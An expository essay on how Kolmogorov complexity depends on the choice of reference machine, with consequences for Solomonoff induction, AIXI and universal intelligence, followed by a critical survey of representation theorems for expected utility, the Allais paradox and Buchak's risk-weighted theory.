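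In Müller's example, the interpreter for the ordinary language, written in the new one, is the single digit 1. The interpreter for the new language, written in the ordinary one, has to contain s, so it is about a million bits long. The theorem still holds, with a constant of about a million bits.

The proof works only if the interpreter leaves the program p unchanged. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) describes a language that can run every program but requires each one to be written in tally marks, so a 20-bit program can need about a million marks. The notes use this example to show that being able to run every program is not sufficient for the theorem, because no constant bounds the extra length.

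Three people arrived at the invariance theorem separately. Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025), in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*, credit Ray Solomonoff with essentially the same theorem in a 1964 paper on prediction, which followed technical reports from the early 1960s. Andrei Kolmogorov published it in 1965 in a paper on the amount of information in an object. Gregory Chaitin's first paper on program length, in 1966, covered only particular kinds of Turing machine, a simple abstract computer. He stated the general result in 1969.

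The theorem also holds when V is not universal. Even if someone designs V purely to give short programs to French novels or chess games, U is at most a constant worse on every string. Universal languages therefore give the smallest possible complexities, up to a constant.

### How much the constant hides

The theorem allows looser variation than the kinds of "up to" that apply to heights and temperatures. The two surveyors' heights differ by the same amount everywhere, whereas the complexities given by two languages can differ by 3 bits on one string and 900 on the next, as long as they stay within the bound. In Müller's strange language, every string but s becomes one bit more complex, while s drops from about a million bits to 1 and becomes simpler than all the others. The statement "x is simpler than y" is guaranteed to survive a change of language only if the gap between their complexities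 is larger than the combined length of the two interpreters. Bauwens and colleagues mention that parity also depends on the language, since every complexity is even in some universal languages and odd in others.

Suppose two languages have 1,000-bit interpreters for each other. For a string of a million coin tosses, the choice between them can change the complexity by at most 0.1% of the string's length. For a 20-bit string, the theorem is useless. Any sensible language can quote the string in little more than 20 bits, so we already knew that the two complexities were within 1,000 bits of each other. The bound can also be too loose to be useful for long strings. If a million zeros have a complexity of 100 bits in one language, the theorem guarantees only that their complexity in the other is between 0 and 1,100 bits.

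Kolmogorov doubted that anyone could choose a language in a non-arbitrary way, but he thought the complexities given by reasonable candidates would differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, so the complexity of *War and Peace* was well defined for practical purposes. In 1977 his student Leonid Levin designed a language and hoped its constant would be no more than several tens of bits. It seems nobody used it afterwards. John Tromp later compressed a universal program to 425 bits in combinatory logic, a very sparse formal language. Bauwens and colleagues are less hopeful about ordinary programming languages. They recall that an interpreter for a language like Pascal once fitted into a few kilobytes, which suggests constants of 10,000 to 100,000 bits.

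Many theorems about complexity don't depend on the constant. In every universal language, the complexity of the first n digits of π grows no faster than the logarithm of n, since a program needs only the recipe for π and the number n. In every universal language, no program can compute complexity or even approximate it to within a constant. For short strings, however, different machines still give different values. *An additively optimal interpreter for approximating Kolmogorov prefix complexity* (2024) sets up a small language for estimating complexities, and the estimates differ from those under some other models of computation.

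### Two complexities, each with its own theorem

The version so far, in which a program can be any string, is called plain complexity. Computer scientists more often use prefix complexity, in which no valid program may be the beginning of another, so the machine can tell from the program itself where it ends. Each version has an invariance theorem for languages of its own kind, and the proof is the same.

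Plain and prefix complexity are close. We can make a plain program of n bits mark its own end by putting its length in front, in a code that takes about 2 log₂ n + 2 bits, or about 42 bits for a program of a million bits. This added length grows with n, and no better code could keep it below a fixed limit. The prefix condition implies that the sum of 2^(−K(x)) over all strings x is at most 1, where K(x) is prefix complexity. If K(x) were at most n + c for every string of n bits, for some constant c, each length n would contribute at least 2ⁿ × 2^(−n−c) = 2^(−c) to the sum, making it infinite. Plain complexity never exceeds n by more than a constant. So no constant bounds the difference between the two measures, and the invariance theorem doesn't help us choose between them.

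The reasons for preferring the prefix version come from elsewhere. One is that in plain complexity, a program's length supplies information in addition to its digits. Suppose an infinite sequence of digits begins 1010111100, which is 700 in binary, and consider its first 710 digits. A program can consist of the last 700 of these, plus a few bits to say how to use them. The machine counts the 700 digits, writes 700 in binary, and prints that in front of them. It prints 710 digits from a program of about 700, even if the sequence has no pattern. The same trick saves ever more digits further along any sequence.

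The trick fails with prefix complexity, and we can define an infinite sequence as random if there is a constant c such that, for every N, its first N digits have a complexity of at least N − c. *The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy* (2026) points out that the smallest c that works depends on the machine, but whether one exists does not. The invariance theorem therefore fully settles which sequences are random, whichever universal machine we use. In 1966 Per Martin-Löf had defined random sequences as those that pass every statistical test of a certain computable kind, and his definition picks out exactly the same sequences.

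The prefix version also has a better chain rule. The complexity of a pair of strings equals that of the first plus that of the second given a shortest program for the first, up to a constant, whereas plain complexity needs a logarithmic correction. Levin and Chaitin introduced prefix complexity independently with different definitions, and Bauwens and colleagues prove that the two definitions give exactly the same set of complexity functions. A third definition doesn't mention programs. Among all whole-number functions K that a computer can approach from above and for which the values 2^(−K(x)) add up to at most 1, there is a smallest one up to a constant, and it is prefix complexity. This agreement is better evidence of a natural concept than invariance is, because the definitions start from different ideas, though it still holds only up to a constant.

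### When complexity goes into the exponent

Levin wanted a small constant because, as he observed, complexity often appears in the exponent of expressions people care about. One example is a measure of the evidence that a coin is unfair. A thousand tails in a row has probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, as does every other sequence of a thousand tosses, but the run of tails is suspicious because it is also simple. Bauwens and colleagues measure the evidence by multiplying the probability of the event by 2 to the power of its complexity. Suppose 100 tosses give a sequence with a complexity of 80 in one language and 95 in another. The result is 2⁻²⁰ in the first language, or about one in a million, which would convince almost anyone that the coin is unfair. In the second it is 2⁻⁵, or one in 32. Bauwens and colleagues see no practical hope of using such a measure as a standard of proof in court.

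Solomonoff used complexity in the exponent to make predictions. His idea was to consider every hypothesis that a computer could calculate and, before seeing any data, to give each one a probability of about 2^(−K), where K is its complexity. Each additional bit in the shortest description halves the probability. This is a universal prior. If a change of machine adds c bits to a hypothesis, it divides the prior probability by 2^c, so the same constant can look trivial in one use and enormous in another:

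| Length of the interpreter | Share of a million-bit string | Factor by which a prior probability can change |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 0.001% | 1,024 |
| 425 bits | 0.04% | about 10¹²⁸ |
| 1,000 bits | 0.1% | about 10³⁰¹ |
| 30,000 bits (under 4 kilobytes) | 3% | about 10⁹⁰³¹ |

For prediction, these factors matter less than one might expect. Sterkenburg (2026) explains why in *Solomonoff induction*. Suppose a forecaster who gave probability p to what happened loses −log₂ p bits, so that a forecast of 1/2 loses one bit and a correct certainty loses nothing. The universal forecaster averages the hypotheses according to their weights, so it gives any sequence of events at least w times the probability that a hypothesis of weight w gives it. Its total loss is therefore at most −log₂ w bits more than that hypothesis's, however long the sequence. If the true hypothesis has a complexity of 50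 on one machine and 1,050 on another, the forecaster loses at most 50 bits more than the hypothesis on the first machine and at most 1,050 more on the second. Over a million forecasts, 1,050 bits is about a thousandth of a bit each. Over the first 1,000 forecasts, it is no useful guarantee, because answering 1/2 every time would lose only 1,000 bits.

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), which defends the method, concedes that for a short sequence we can always find a machine that predicts any continuation we like, but argues that this effect fades as the sequence grows. For short sequences, it recommends putting what we already know, even all of scientific knowledge, in front of the data. The sequence is then long from the start, so the choice of machine hardly affects the predictions. This is a good reply as long as nobody picks the machine after looking at that knowledge.

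The universal forecaster, however, is not computable. The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 why no computable forecaster can take its place. Given any computable forecaster, we can write a program that always produces the digit to which that forecaster gives a probability of at most 1/2. The result is a computable sequence that the forecaster never learns to predict, though Solomonoff's method would. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) applies this to two defences of the method. One is that the choice of machine doesn't matter because all the forecasts converge in the end. The other is that uncomputability doesn't matter because we can use an approximation. But no computable approximation converges in the way that the first defence requires, so a defender can't use both.

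### Agents that never find out

A forecaster sees the next digit whatever it predicted, so it eventually corrects its mistakes, but an agent that chooses actions sees only the consequences of the actions it takes. Marcus Hutter's AIXI is an idealised, uncomputable agent of this kind. It gives every computable environment a prior probability of about 2^(−K), where K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, and always takes the action with the highest expected future reward.

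*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how badly this can go. For any computable policy (any rule for acting that a program could follow), it constructs an environment that behaves like the ordinary mixture of all environments while the agent follows the policy. Once the agent departs from the policy, the environment never gives reward again, a condition the paper calls hell. Mixing this environment with the ordinary mixture in the ratio 100 to 1 still gives a universal prior, which some universal machine generates.

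While the agent follows the policy, both parts of the mixture predict the same observations, so no observation changes the ratio of 100 to 1. If the agent departs from the policy, only the smaller part can give any reward, and since total reward is at most 1, the expected reward is at most 1/101. The agent therefore sticks to the policy whenever it expects the policy to earn more than 0.01. Leike and Hutter give the example of guessing binary digits, with a reward for each correct guess. If the policy gets every third digit right, the agent keeps getting a third of them right forever, although random guessing would get half. It still learns to predict the consequences of its own actions perfectly, so the guarantee for forecasting holds but doesn't lead it to better actions.

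The interpreters between the ordinary machine and the bad machine that generates this prior are not especially long, so the bad machine can't be dismissed as absurd. In this example, running the ordinary machine's programs on the bad machine takes 7 extra bits. The interpreter in the other direction has to encode the ordinary machine, the policy and the number 0.01, which takes few bits if the policy is simple. So the fact that reasonable machines differ only by a small constant does not protect the agent from a bad prior. Leike and Hutter conclude that there can be no invariance theorem for AIXI.

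This matters for a well-known definition of intelligence. Shane Legg and Hutter define it informally as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ, and V(π, μ) is the total reward, at most 1, that agent π can expect in μ. Deep Blue, the chess computer, gets a very low score, because chess is a single, fairly complex environment and the machine can do nothing else. AIXI gets the highest score possible. Legg and Hutter presented the measure as free of the cultural bias of human intelligence tests, since it rests on universal computation, and remarked that K is nearly independent of the reference machine.

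The intelligence score Υ depends heavily on the choice of universal machine. Switching between machines linked by a 10-bit interpreter can divide a score by up to 1,024, so an agent that scores 0.9 on one machine may score less than 0.001 on the other. Rankings can change too. Suppose an environment never gives any reward if the agent takes the first action that AIXI, as defined by one machine, would take, and gives full reward forever if it takes any other. A second machine can give this environment nearly all the weight. On that machine's measure, the original AIXI scores almost 0, while many agents that begin differently score almost 1. Leike and Hutter prove that for any computable policy, including "do nothing", some universal machine gives it almost the highest score available. The choice of machine therefore matters even when Υ is used only to rank agents by intelligence.

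Other critics object to the weights themselves, and their objection would remain even if everyone agreed on a reference machine. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to relate intelligence to success in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses.

### Is there a natural machine?

One proposal for ruling out unnatural machines is to accept only those that have short interpreters to and from some reference machine. Leike and Hutter note that this only moves the problem, since we then have to choose the reference machine.

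Müller tried to avoid any such starting point. He observed that unnatural machines are hard to imitate. The language built around the million tosses can imitate the ordinary one after reading a single digit, but the ordinary one needs about a million digits to imitate it. He therefore imagined a random walk among universal machines. Once a machine has read one digit, it treats the rest of its input as some machine would, and the walk moves to that machine. When both digits lead to universal machines, a coin toss decides between them. If the walk spent a fixed share of its time at each machine in the long run, those shares would be natural weights. We could then use them to average the machines' probabilities for any string, with no arbitrary choice left.

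Müller proved that the walk has no long-run shares. He constructed a sequence of universal machines in which the i-th reads i digits and, unless they are all zeros, turns into the next machine. The chance of moving on is 1 − 2^(−i), which approaches 1 so fast that a walk starting at the first machine has a more than 28% chance of never leaving the sequence, and so of never returning to any machine it has visited.

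For some restricted collections of machines, the walk does settle into fixed probabilities. But it then also does so for the collection we get by renaming the outputs, where a computable rule pairs each string with another and every machine prints the partner. Each string's probability passes to its partner, and nothing in the construction favours one set of names. Müller illustrates this with a gas. We can describe its state as a string that lists the particles' positions before their velocities or the other way round, and each order gives the state a somewhat different complexity. Entropy doesn't have this problem, because it depends only on the probabilities of the outcomes and not on their names.

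Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the constant must fail. He proves this for his own method but only argues that it extends to all others. The argument seems right for any method that treats all encodings alike. A method could avoid this result by favouring one encoding, but then we would need a reason from outside the theory of computation to favour it. Müller's later paper *Law without law* (2017), which tries to derive features of physics from algorithmic probability, relies only on the weak kind of independence, in which two machines' probabilities stay within a constant factor of each other.

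More recent work hasn't found a natural machine either. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) gives what it calls a partial answer, that a class of machines that is good for induction can't allow arbitrary weights on its members. This is a condition for a solution and doesn't pick out a machine. It fits Leike and Hutter's construction, which relies on the freedom to mix any computable environment into a universal prior with any weight. Other papers, such as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), fix one machine by convention. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls the universal prior "not an arbitrary choice", arguing that it follows from first principles. That is a fair defence of the family of priors, since each of them does almost as well as any computable forecaster in the long run. But the first principles don't select one prior from the family, and AIXI's behaviour depends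 on which one it uses.

Putting existing knowledge before the data works for forecasting, but it doesn't solve the agent's problem. A record of unpunished past actions refutes the threat attached to one policy, but another computable policy matches the whole record and becomes rigid only afterward, so the threat can attach to that policy instead.

A more promising remedy is to change the agent. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp adds deliberate exploration to AIXI, and its average reward approaches the best achievable from its situation whatever the reference machine. However, it has to try actions that it expects to be extremely dangerous or to lose a great deal of reward. The guarantee is also limited because it compares the agent only with what is still possible. An agent stuck in an inescapable trap with very little reward available can meet the standard by collecting that small amount.

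## What do representation theorems for utility settle?

AIXI ranks its actions by expected reward, the probability-weighted average of the possible rewards. It isn't obvious why an agent should use the average and not, say, the worst possible outcome. Economists and philosophers justify using the average with representation theorems. Such a theorem proves that if a person's preferences are consistent in certain ways, her preferences are exactly those of someone who maximises the average of some quantity, which is called her utility.

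### Building a scale from lotteries

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published the best-known of these theorems in 1944. It is about preferences between lotteries, which give prizes with known probabilities. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains, the theorem has four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or finds them equally good.
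- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: A is at least as good as B exactly when a chance p of A, and otherwise C, is at least as good as a chance p of B, and otherwise C. This holds for every C and every p above zero.

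She must also care only about the overall probability of each final prize, so she values a lottery whose prizes are further lotteries the same as a single lottery with those probabilities.

Suppose Anna prefers a piano to a guitar and a guitar to a whistle. By continuity, some lottery between the piano and the whistle is exactly as good to her as the guitar. Say that lottery gives a 70% chance of the piano. No other chance would make the lottery exactly as good as the guitar, because independence makes a higher chance of the piano always better. For example, raising the chance from 70% to 80% only changes ten tickets in a hundred, which now give a piano instead of a whistle. We can then give the piano a utility of 1, the whistle 0 and the guitar 0.7.

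Suppose we now offer Anna a lottery with a 50% chance of the guitar, 30% of the piano and 20% of the whistle. By independence, she won't mind if we replace the guitar with a 70% chance of the piano and a 30% chance of the whistle, which she finds equally good. She then gets the piano with probability 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.65 and otherwise the whistle. This is worse than a 70% chance of the piano, so she would rather have the guitar for certain. The 0.65 is also the lottery's expected utility, 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0. Every lottery reduces to a chance of the piano in this way, so Anna always prefers the one with the higher expected utility. Conversely, anyone who maximises expected utility satisfies all four axioms.

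The scale is unique up to a positive affine transformation. Any other scale that ranks lotteries by their averages must put the guitar 70% of the way from the whistle to the piano, so choosing numbers for the whistle and the piano fixes the guitar's number. If the whistle is 20 and the piano 120, the guitar is 90.

Suppose a flute is as good to Anna as a 35% chance of the piano. The guitar then has twice the flute's utility on the scale from 0 to 1, but on the other scale the guitar is at 90 and the flute at 55, so "twice as good" has no meaning. Ratios of differences are the same on both scales. The difference between flute and guitar is 7/6 of the difference between guitar and piano, whether we compute it as 0.35/0.30 or 35/30. We also can't use these utilities to compare people, because Bob may share all of Anna's preferences and yet be delighted by a piano that she considers only the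 least bad option.

Even the ratios of differences depend on using averages. We can replace each utility u by e^u, which gives the whistle, flute, guitar and piano 1, 1.42, 2.01 and 2.72. If we then raise each number to the power of its probability and multiply the results, instead of averaging, we rank all lotteries exactly as before. But the step from flute to guitar, 0.59, is now smaller than the step from guitar to piano, 0.71. The theorem fixes the utilities once we have chosen the form of the representation, just as the theorem about rods fixed their lengths once we had decided to add them.

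### How good are the axioms?

The usual argument for transitivity is that people who violate it can lose money and get nothing in return. If Anna preferred the guitar to the whistle, the piano to the guitar, and the whistle to the piano, she would pay a little each time to swap her instrument for one she preferred, and after three swaps she would have her original instrument and less money.

People cross a road to pick up a $10 note, even though crossing carries a tiny risk of death. This includes people to whom continuity seems wrong because they think they would never risk their lives for $10.

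Completeness is harder to defend. Someone may be unable to say whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more people to live to sixty. Economists who equate preferences with choices don't have this problem, because a person who faces two options has to choose one. Those who think of a preference as a judgment often fall back on a requirement due to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, that it should be possible to fill the gaps without breaking the other rules. This weakens the uniqueness result. If Anna can say only that the guitar is better than a 60% chance of the piano and worse than an 80% chance, the guitar's utility could be any number in between.

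### Beliefs from bets

Outside casinos, people seldom know the probabilities. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved a theorem that derives both probabilities and utilities from preferences. In his framework, a state is a possible condition of the world that the person can't control, such as rain. An outcome is what happens to her, such as a wet walk, and an act assigns an outcome to every state.

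Savage's axioms imply that someone who would rather win a prize if it rains than win the same prize if it doesn't considers rain more likely. We can turn such comparisons into numbers by tossing a fair coin three times, which gives eight equally likely results. If Anna would rather bet on rain than on any five of these results, but would rather bet on six of them than on rain, her probability of rain is between 5/8 and 6/8. With more tosses, we can narrow the range as far as we like. One of Savage's axioms guarantees that the states can be divided this finely.

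His other axioms require that

- preferences between acts are complete and transitive;
- a preference between two acts doesn't depend on what happens in states where both have the same outcome (the sure-thing principle, his version of independence);
- the ranking of outcomes is the same in every state (state neutrality);
- the size of the prize doesn't affect which event the person would rather bet on;
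- she is not indifferent between all acts.

If Anna's preferences satisfy these axioms, there is exactly one probability function, and a utility function unique up to a positive affine transformation, such that she always prefers the act with the higher expected utility.

### The assumption behind the unique probabilities

Savage's uniqueness claim depends on giving each outcome the same utility in every state. *State-Dependent Utilities* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1990) examines what happens without that assumption. Suppose Anna considers a boom and a slump equally likely, while Clara thinks a boom has probability 0.8. Clara's utilities are all 0.625 times Anna's in a boom and 2.5 times Anna's in a slump. If an act gives Anna a utility of 10 in a boom and 4 in a slump, its expected utility for her is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7. For Clara it is 0.8 × 6.25 + 0.2 × 10, which is also 7.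 Their expected utilities are equal for every act, because 0.8 × 0.625 and 0.2 × 2.5 are both 0.5. Anna and Clara therefore have the same preferences between all acts, so no axiom about preferences can distinguish between them.

The simplicity of constant utilities does not always give us a reason to describe both women as we describe Anna, because it is not always clear which outcomes to hold constant. Suppose the utilities in the example come from euros, with one unit per euro for Anna, and that a peso will be worth €1.60 in a boom and €0.40 in a slump. A peso then has a utility of 1.6 in a boom and 0.4 in a slump for Anna, but a utility of 1 in both states for Clara (1.6 × 0.625 and 0.4 × 2.5). An economist who offers bets in euros and assumes that a euro always has the same utility will conclude that a boom has probability 0.5, whereas an economist who does this with pesos will arrive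 at 0.8.

State neutrality doesn't settle which economist is right, because it lets us use either euros or pesos alone as outcomes. It does rule out counting both as outcomes, since a peso is better than a euro in a boom and worse in a slump.

Another reply is to describe outcomes so fully that their value can't vary, for example as "a euro in a slump, when money is tight". But Savage's theorem requires preferences over every assignment of outcomes to states, including an act that yields this slump euro in a boom. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of an act that leads to a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains. Nobody could perform such an act, and it's hard to say what preferring it would mean.

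Meacham and Weisberg (2011) point out in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* that people arguably have utilities that vary with the state, and that the standard theorems can't represent such people correctly.

### Jeffrey's theory and its weaker uniqueness

Jeffrey's own theory, published in 1965, avoids the impossible acts. In it, a person has preferences between propositions, such as "I get the job", and need not consider any combination that couldn't occur. The desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by how likely each is given that the proposition is true. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the representation theorem for this theory.

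In exchange, the uniqueness result is weaker. Suppose Anna thinks she has a 0.5 probability of getting a job, which has desirability 1, while not getting it has desirability −1. We can describe the same preferences by multiplying the probability of every proposition by 1 + 0.6D, where D is its desirability, and dividing D by the same factor. Getting the job then has probability 0.8 and desirability 0.625, and not getting it has probability 0.2 and desirability −2.5. These are the figures from the boom and the slump, except that the last one is negative. The ranking of propositions stays the same, because D/(1 + 0.6D) increases with D.

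In Jeffrey's theory, then, Anna's preferences don't even show whether she considers getting the job more likely than not. Steele and Stefánsson (2020) explain why in *Notes to Decision Theory*, a supplement to the encyclopedia's article. If two probability functions on an infinite domain like Bolker's rank all propositions in the same order of likelihood, they are the same function. So if preferences allow more than one function, those functions must rank some propositions differently.

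Ratios of differences change as well. The status quo has desirability 0 in both descriptions. In the old one, it is midway between getting the job and not getting it, but in the new one it is four times as far from not getting the job as from getting it. The ordinary uniqueness returns only if desirability has neither an upper nor a lower limit, because then any factor of the form 1 + cD, with c other than 0, would become negative somewhere.

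| Theorem | Preferences between | What they fix about beliefs | What they fix about utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | lotteries | nothing, because the probabilities are given | ratios of differences |
| Savage | acts, including impossible ones | one probability function, if utility doesn't vary with the state | ratios of differences |
| Jeffrey–Bolker | propositions | not even the order of likelihood | the ranking, and ratios of differences only if desirability is unlimited |

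### The Allais choices

In the early 1950s the French economist Maurice Allais devised choices in which many people violate independence. The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia uses a hundred numbered tickets, one of which wins:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

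Many people prefer L2 to L1 because they don't want to risk getting nothing when they could be certain of $2,400. The same people often prefer L3 to L4, because they will probably get nothing either way and the larger prize seems worth having one fewer winning ticket. No utility function allows both preferences. Let $0 have utility 0. Preferring L2 to L1 means 0.34 times the utility of $2,400 is greater than 0.33 times the utility of $2,500, and preferring L3 to L4 means the first product is smaller.

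How much this matters depends on what the axioms are for. Ahmed, in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, distinguishes axioms as descriptions of the choices people make from axioms as recommendations, which describe the choices rational people make. There is strong evidence against the axioms as descriptions. Meacham and Weisberg cite experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which people reliably made Allais-type choices, and work by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic that suggests people habitually violate transitivity too. The axioms could still hold as recommendations if these choices were mistakes, but many people who make them see nothing irrational in them, even after someone has explained the conflict with the axioms.

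Defenders of expected utility can instead redescribe the outcomes, a strategy that *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014) discusses. Winning nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 is arguably worse than just winning nothing. Let $2,400 have utility 1, $2,500 have 1.04 and an ordinary $0 have 0. L3 then has a higher expected utility than L4, since 0.33 × 1.04 = 0.343 and 0.34 × 1 = 0.34. L2 has a higher expected utility than L1 if the disappointing $0 has a utility below −0.32, which is a modest penalty for a bad regret.

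This may well be a true account of some people, but it has two weaknesses as a general defence. If we may always split an outcome in two when a preference doesn't fit, the axioms no longer rule out any preferences. The theorem also needs lotteries in which any outcome can be certain, and nobody can be certain to receive "nothing, after turning down a certain $2,400" unless they had an alternative to turn down. The redescribed outcomes therefore reintroduce the impossible acts.

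### A rival with its own theorem

The philosopher Lara Buchak takes the Allais choices at face value. In her book *Risk and Rationality* (2013), she argues that maximising expected utility is one rational way to choose, but not the only one. Her rule, risk-weighted expected utility, adds a function r that represents a person's attitude to risk.

Risk-weighted expected utility starts with the utility of the worst outcome. For each step up to the next better outcome, it adds the gain in utility times r(p), where p is the probability of getting that outcome or a better one. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p² and utility is proportional to money, a coin toss between $0 and $100 is worth 0.25 × $100 = $25, so the person is strongly averse to risk. *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014) notes that r(p) = √p describes someone who seeks risk.

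Suppose r(p) = p^1.2 and utility equals the number of dollars. L1 pays at least 2,400 with probability 0.99 and a further 100 with probability 0.33, so it is worth 2,400 × 0.99^1.2 + 100 × 0.33^1.2, or about 2,397.7. L2 is worth 2,400, L3 about 660.9 and L4 about 657.6. The rule therefore ranks L2 above L1 and L3 above L4, which matches both Allais choices without redescribing any outcome. Not every risk-averse r gives this result, since r(p) = p² would rank L4 above L3.

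This rule has a representation theorem too. A review of *Risk and Rationality* explains that the proof roughly follows Savage's technique. Preferences that satisfy Buchak's axioms determine a person's probabilities, her function r and, up to a positive affine transformation, her utilities. The main change from Savage is a weaker sure-thing principle, which applies only when the states have the same order from worse to better under all the acts. Ticket 1 is worse than tickets 35–100 in L1 but better in L4, so the principle doesn't apply to the Allais choices.

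Expected utility is thus a special case of Buchak's rule, much as Shannon's entropy is the q = 1 case of the Rényi and Tsallis families. Buchak's rule has an advantage, though, because her theorem derives r from the same preferences as the utilities and probabilities, while anyone using Tsallis entropy has to pick q or estimate it from data.

There is also evidence that utility alone can't explain ordinary caution, from an argument the economist Matthew Rabin published in 2000. Suppose Anna would turn down a coin toss in which she could lose $100 or win $110, however rich she was. If her only reason is that extra money matters less to her as she gets richer, a dollar must be worth less than 10/11 as much to her once she is $210 richer. Each further $210 is then worth less than 10/11 as much as the one before, and adding these up shows that even a billion dollars is worth at most 2,310 times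 as much to her as her next dollar. Losses grow more painful at the same rate, so losing $2,000 hurts her more than winning a billion would help. She would therefore refuse a coin toss between losing $2,000 and winning a billion, which almost nobody would do.

A risk function explains why Anna refuses the small toss without implying the absurd refusal. If r(0.5) = 0.45 and utility is proportional to money, the toss between losing $100 and winning $110 is worth 0.45 × 110 − 0.55 × 100 = −5.5, so she refuses it, but she would accept a toss between losing $2,000 and winning $3,000. In *On Risk and Rationality*, Armendt considers Rabin's result strong evidence that the shape of the utility curve can't fully explain plausible levels of risk aversion, though he questions whether one risk function applies to all of a person's decisions.

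With enough redescription of outcomes, the standard theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's theory allows, so choices alone can't refute it. Both theories have a representation theorem, so having one doesn't favor either. The dispute is about whether a reasonable person may care about how the possible outcomes of a gamble compare with one another, or only about each outcome and its probability.

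### Being representable and being

Another objection applies even to someone whose preferences satisfy all the axioms. Meacham and Weisberg observe that we can represent a cash machine as a human bank teller with a tireless work ethic, though it isn't one. Similarly, a theorem showing that someone can be represented as maximising expected utility doesn't show that she does. This is also one reason to doubt that such theorems reveal the goals of AI systems.

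Their main example is Sherlock Holmes, who begins as an expected-utility maximiser. A blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty, but he keeps his old preferences between courses of action. He now wants to endanger Irene Adler and believes a certain plan would do it, yet he still prefers the plan that keeps her safe. Because the theorem is applied only to his preferences, it wrongly assigns him his old beliefs and desires.

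The philosopher Lyle Zynda argued in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* (2000) that preferences that fit one probability function also fit many sets of numbers that are not probabilities. In Meacham and Weisberg's example, each probability p becomes 1/(1 − p) − 2, so that 0.5 becomes 0, 0.75 becomes 2 and 0.9 becomes 8. These numbers don't add up as probabilities must. But a person with these degrees of belief would choose exactly as an expected-utility maximiser does if she gave each outcome a weight of 1 − 1/(x + 2), where x is her degree of belief in it. Savage's theorem gives only one set of beliefs because it allows only probabilities and only one way of combining them with utilities.

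The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* replies with an inference to the best explanation. If someone's preferences fit the expected-utility pattern, the most likely reason is that the pattern describes her actual beliefs and desires. This reply works well against the strange numbers in the last example, since nobody has a reason to believe in them except to make the point. It works less well against Clara, whose concern for money in a slump is ordinary. It also requires preferences that fit the pattern, and the experiments suggest that most people's don't.

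Zynda's own response was to treat all representations of the same preferences as different notations for one state of mind. On this view, only what the representations have in common is real. Anna can think rain more likely than snow, but it makes no sense to say how much more likely. Meacham and Weisberg think this gives up too much. You would hardly have to think before betting on 2 + 2 = 4 rather than on George W. Bush's being an alien, but you might hesitate between betting that Bush is an alien and betting that Dick Cheney is. The obvious explanation is that the difference in your confidence is larger in the first case. Zynda's response also works badly with Jeffrey's theory, where different representations of the same preferences can disagree even about which of two propositions is more likely.

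### Utility as a description and as a quantity in the mind

Many economists use "utility" only as a summary of preferences. The objection from representability doesn't apply to this use, because nobody is claiming that Anna has the number 0.7 in her head. The number means that she finds the guitar as good as a 70% chance of the piano, and the theorem guarantees that a few such comparisons determine her preferences over all lotteries. Its uniqueness clause shows which statements about utility are statements about her preferences. "The guitar is closer to the piano than to the whistle" is one, because it predicts which gambles she would accept.

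On the descriptive reading, telling Anna to maximise expected utility adds nothing to telling her to obey the axioms. Meacham and Weisberg conclude that the theorem is beside the point, because its conclusion then only restates an assumption. This seems too strong. Gilboa and colleagues' point about persuasion applies here, because a person can accept the four axioms one by one without noticing that they commit her to weighing outcomes by their probabilities. But the theorem can persuade only people who accept independence, and someone who has thought about the Allais choices may not.

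On the other reading, utility is a psychological quantity, such as how strongly Anna desires a prize or how much she would enjoy it, and her preferences result from it. Here the theorem shows much less. Suppose a guitar would give Anna 49% of the enjoyment that a piano would, a whistle would give her none, and she dislikes gambling with her enjoyment so much that she maximises the average of its square root. Her preferences satisfy all four axioms, but the theorem gives the guitar a utility of √0.49 = 0.7, and her choices between lotteries don't reveal the 0.49.

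We can draw conclusions about a person's mind from the theorem only if we assume that the beliefs and utilities in the representation are the person's own. Meacham and Weisberg argue that this assumption fails both as a claim about actual people and as a claim about how people would think if they satisfied the axioms. The first claim conflicts with the evidence. Many people will drive across town to save $10 on $50 worth of groceries, but not on a $2,295 computer. People also give in to temptations they know are against their interests. Some researchers still defend expected utility as an approximation, but Meacham and Weisberg reply that equally general theories, such as Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, predict choices better. There is no evidence for or against the second claim, since people who satisfied the axioms would be very unlike us.

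The assumption could instead be a definition, so that "utility" means whatever number the theorem provides. Then everyone who has utilities automatically maximises their expected value, and it makes no sense to say that someone ought to maximise it. People who make the Allais choices would have no utilities.

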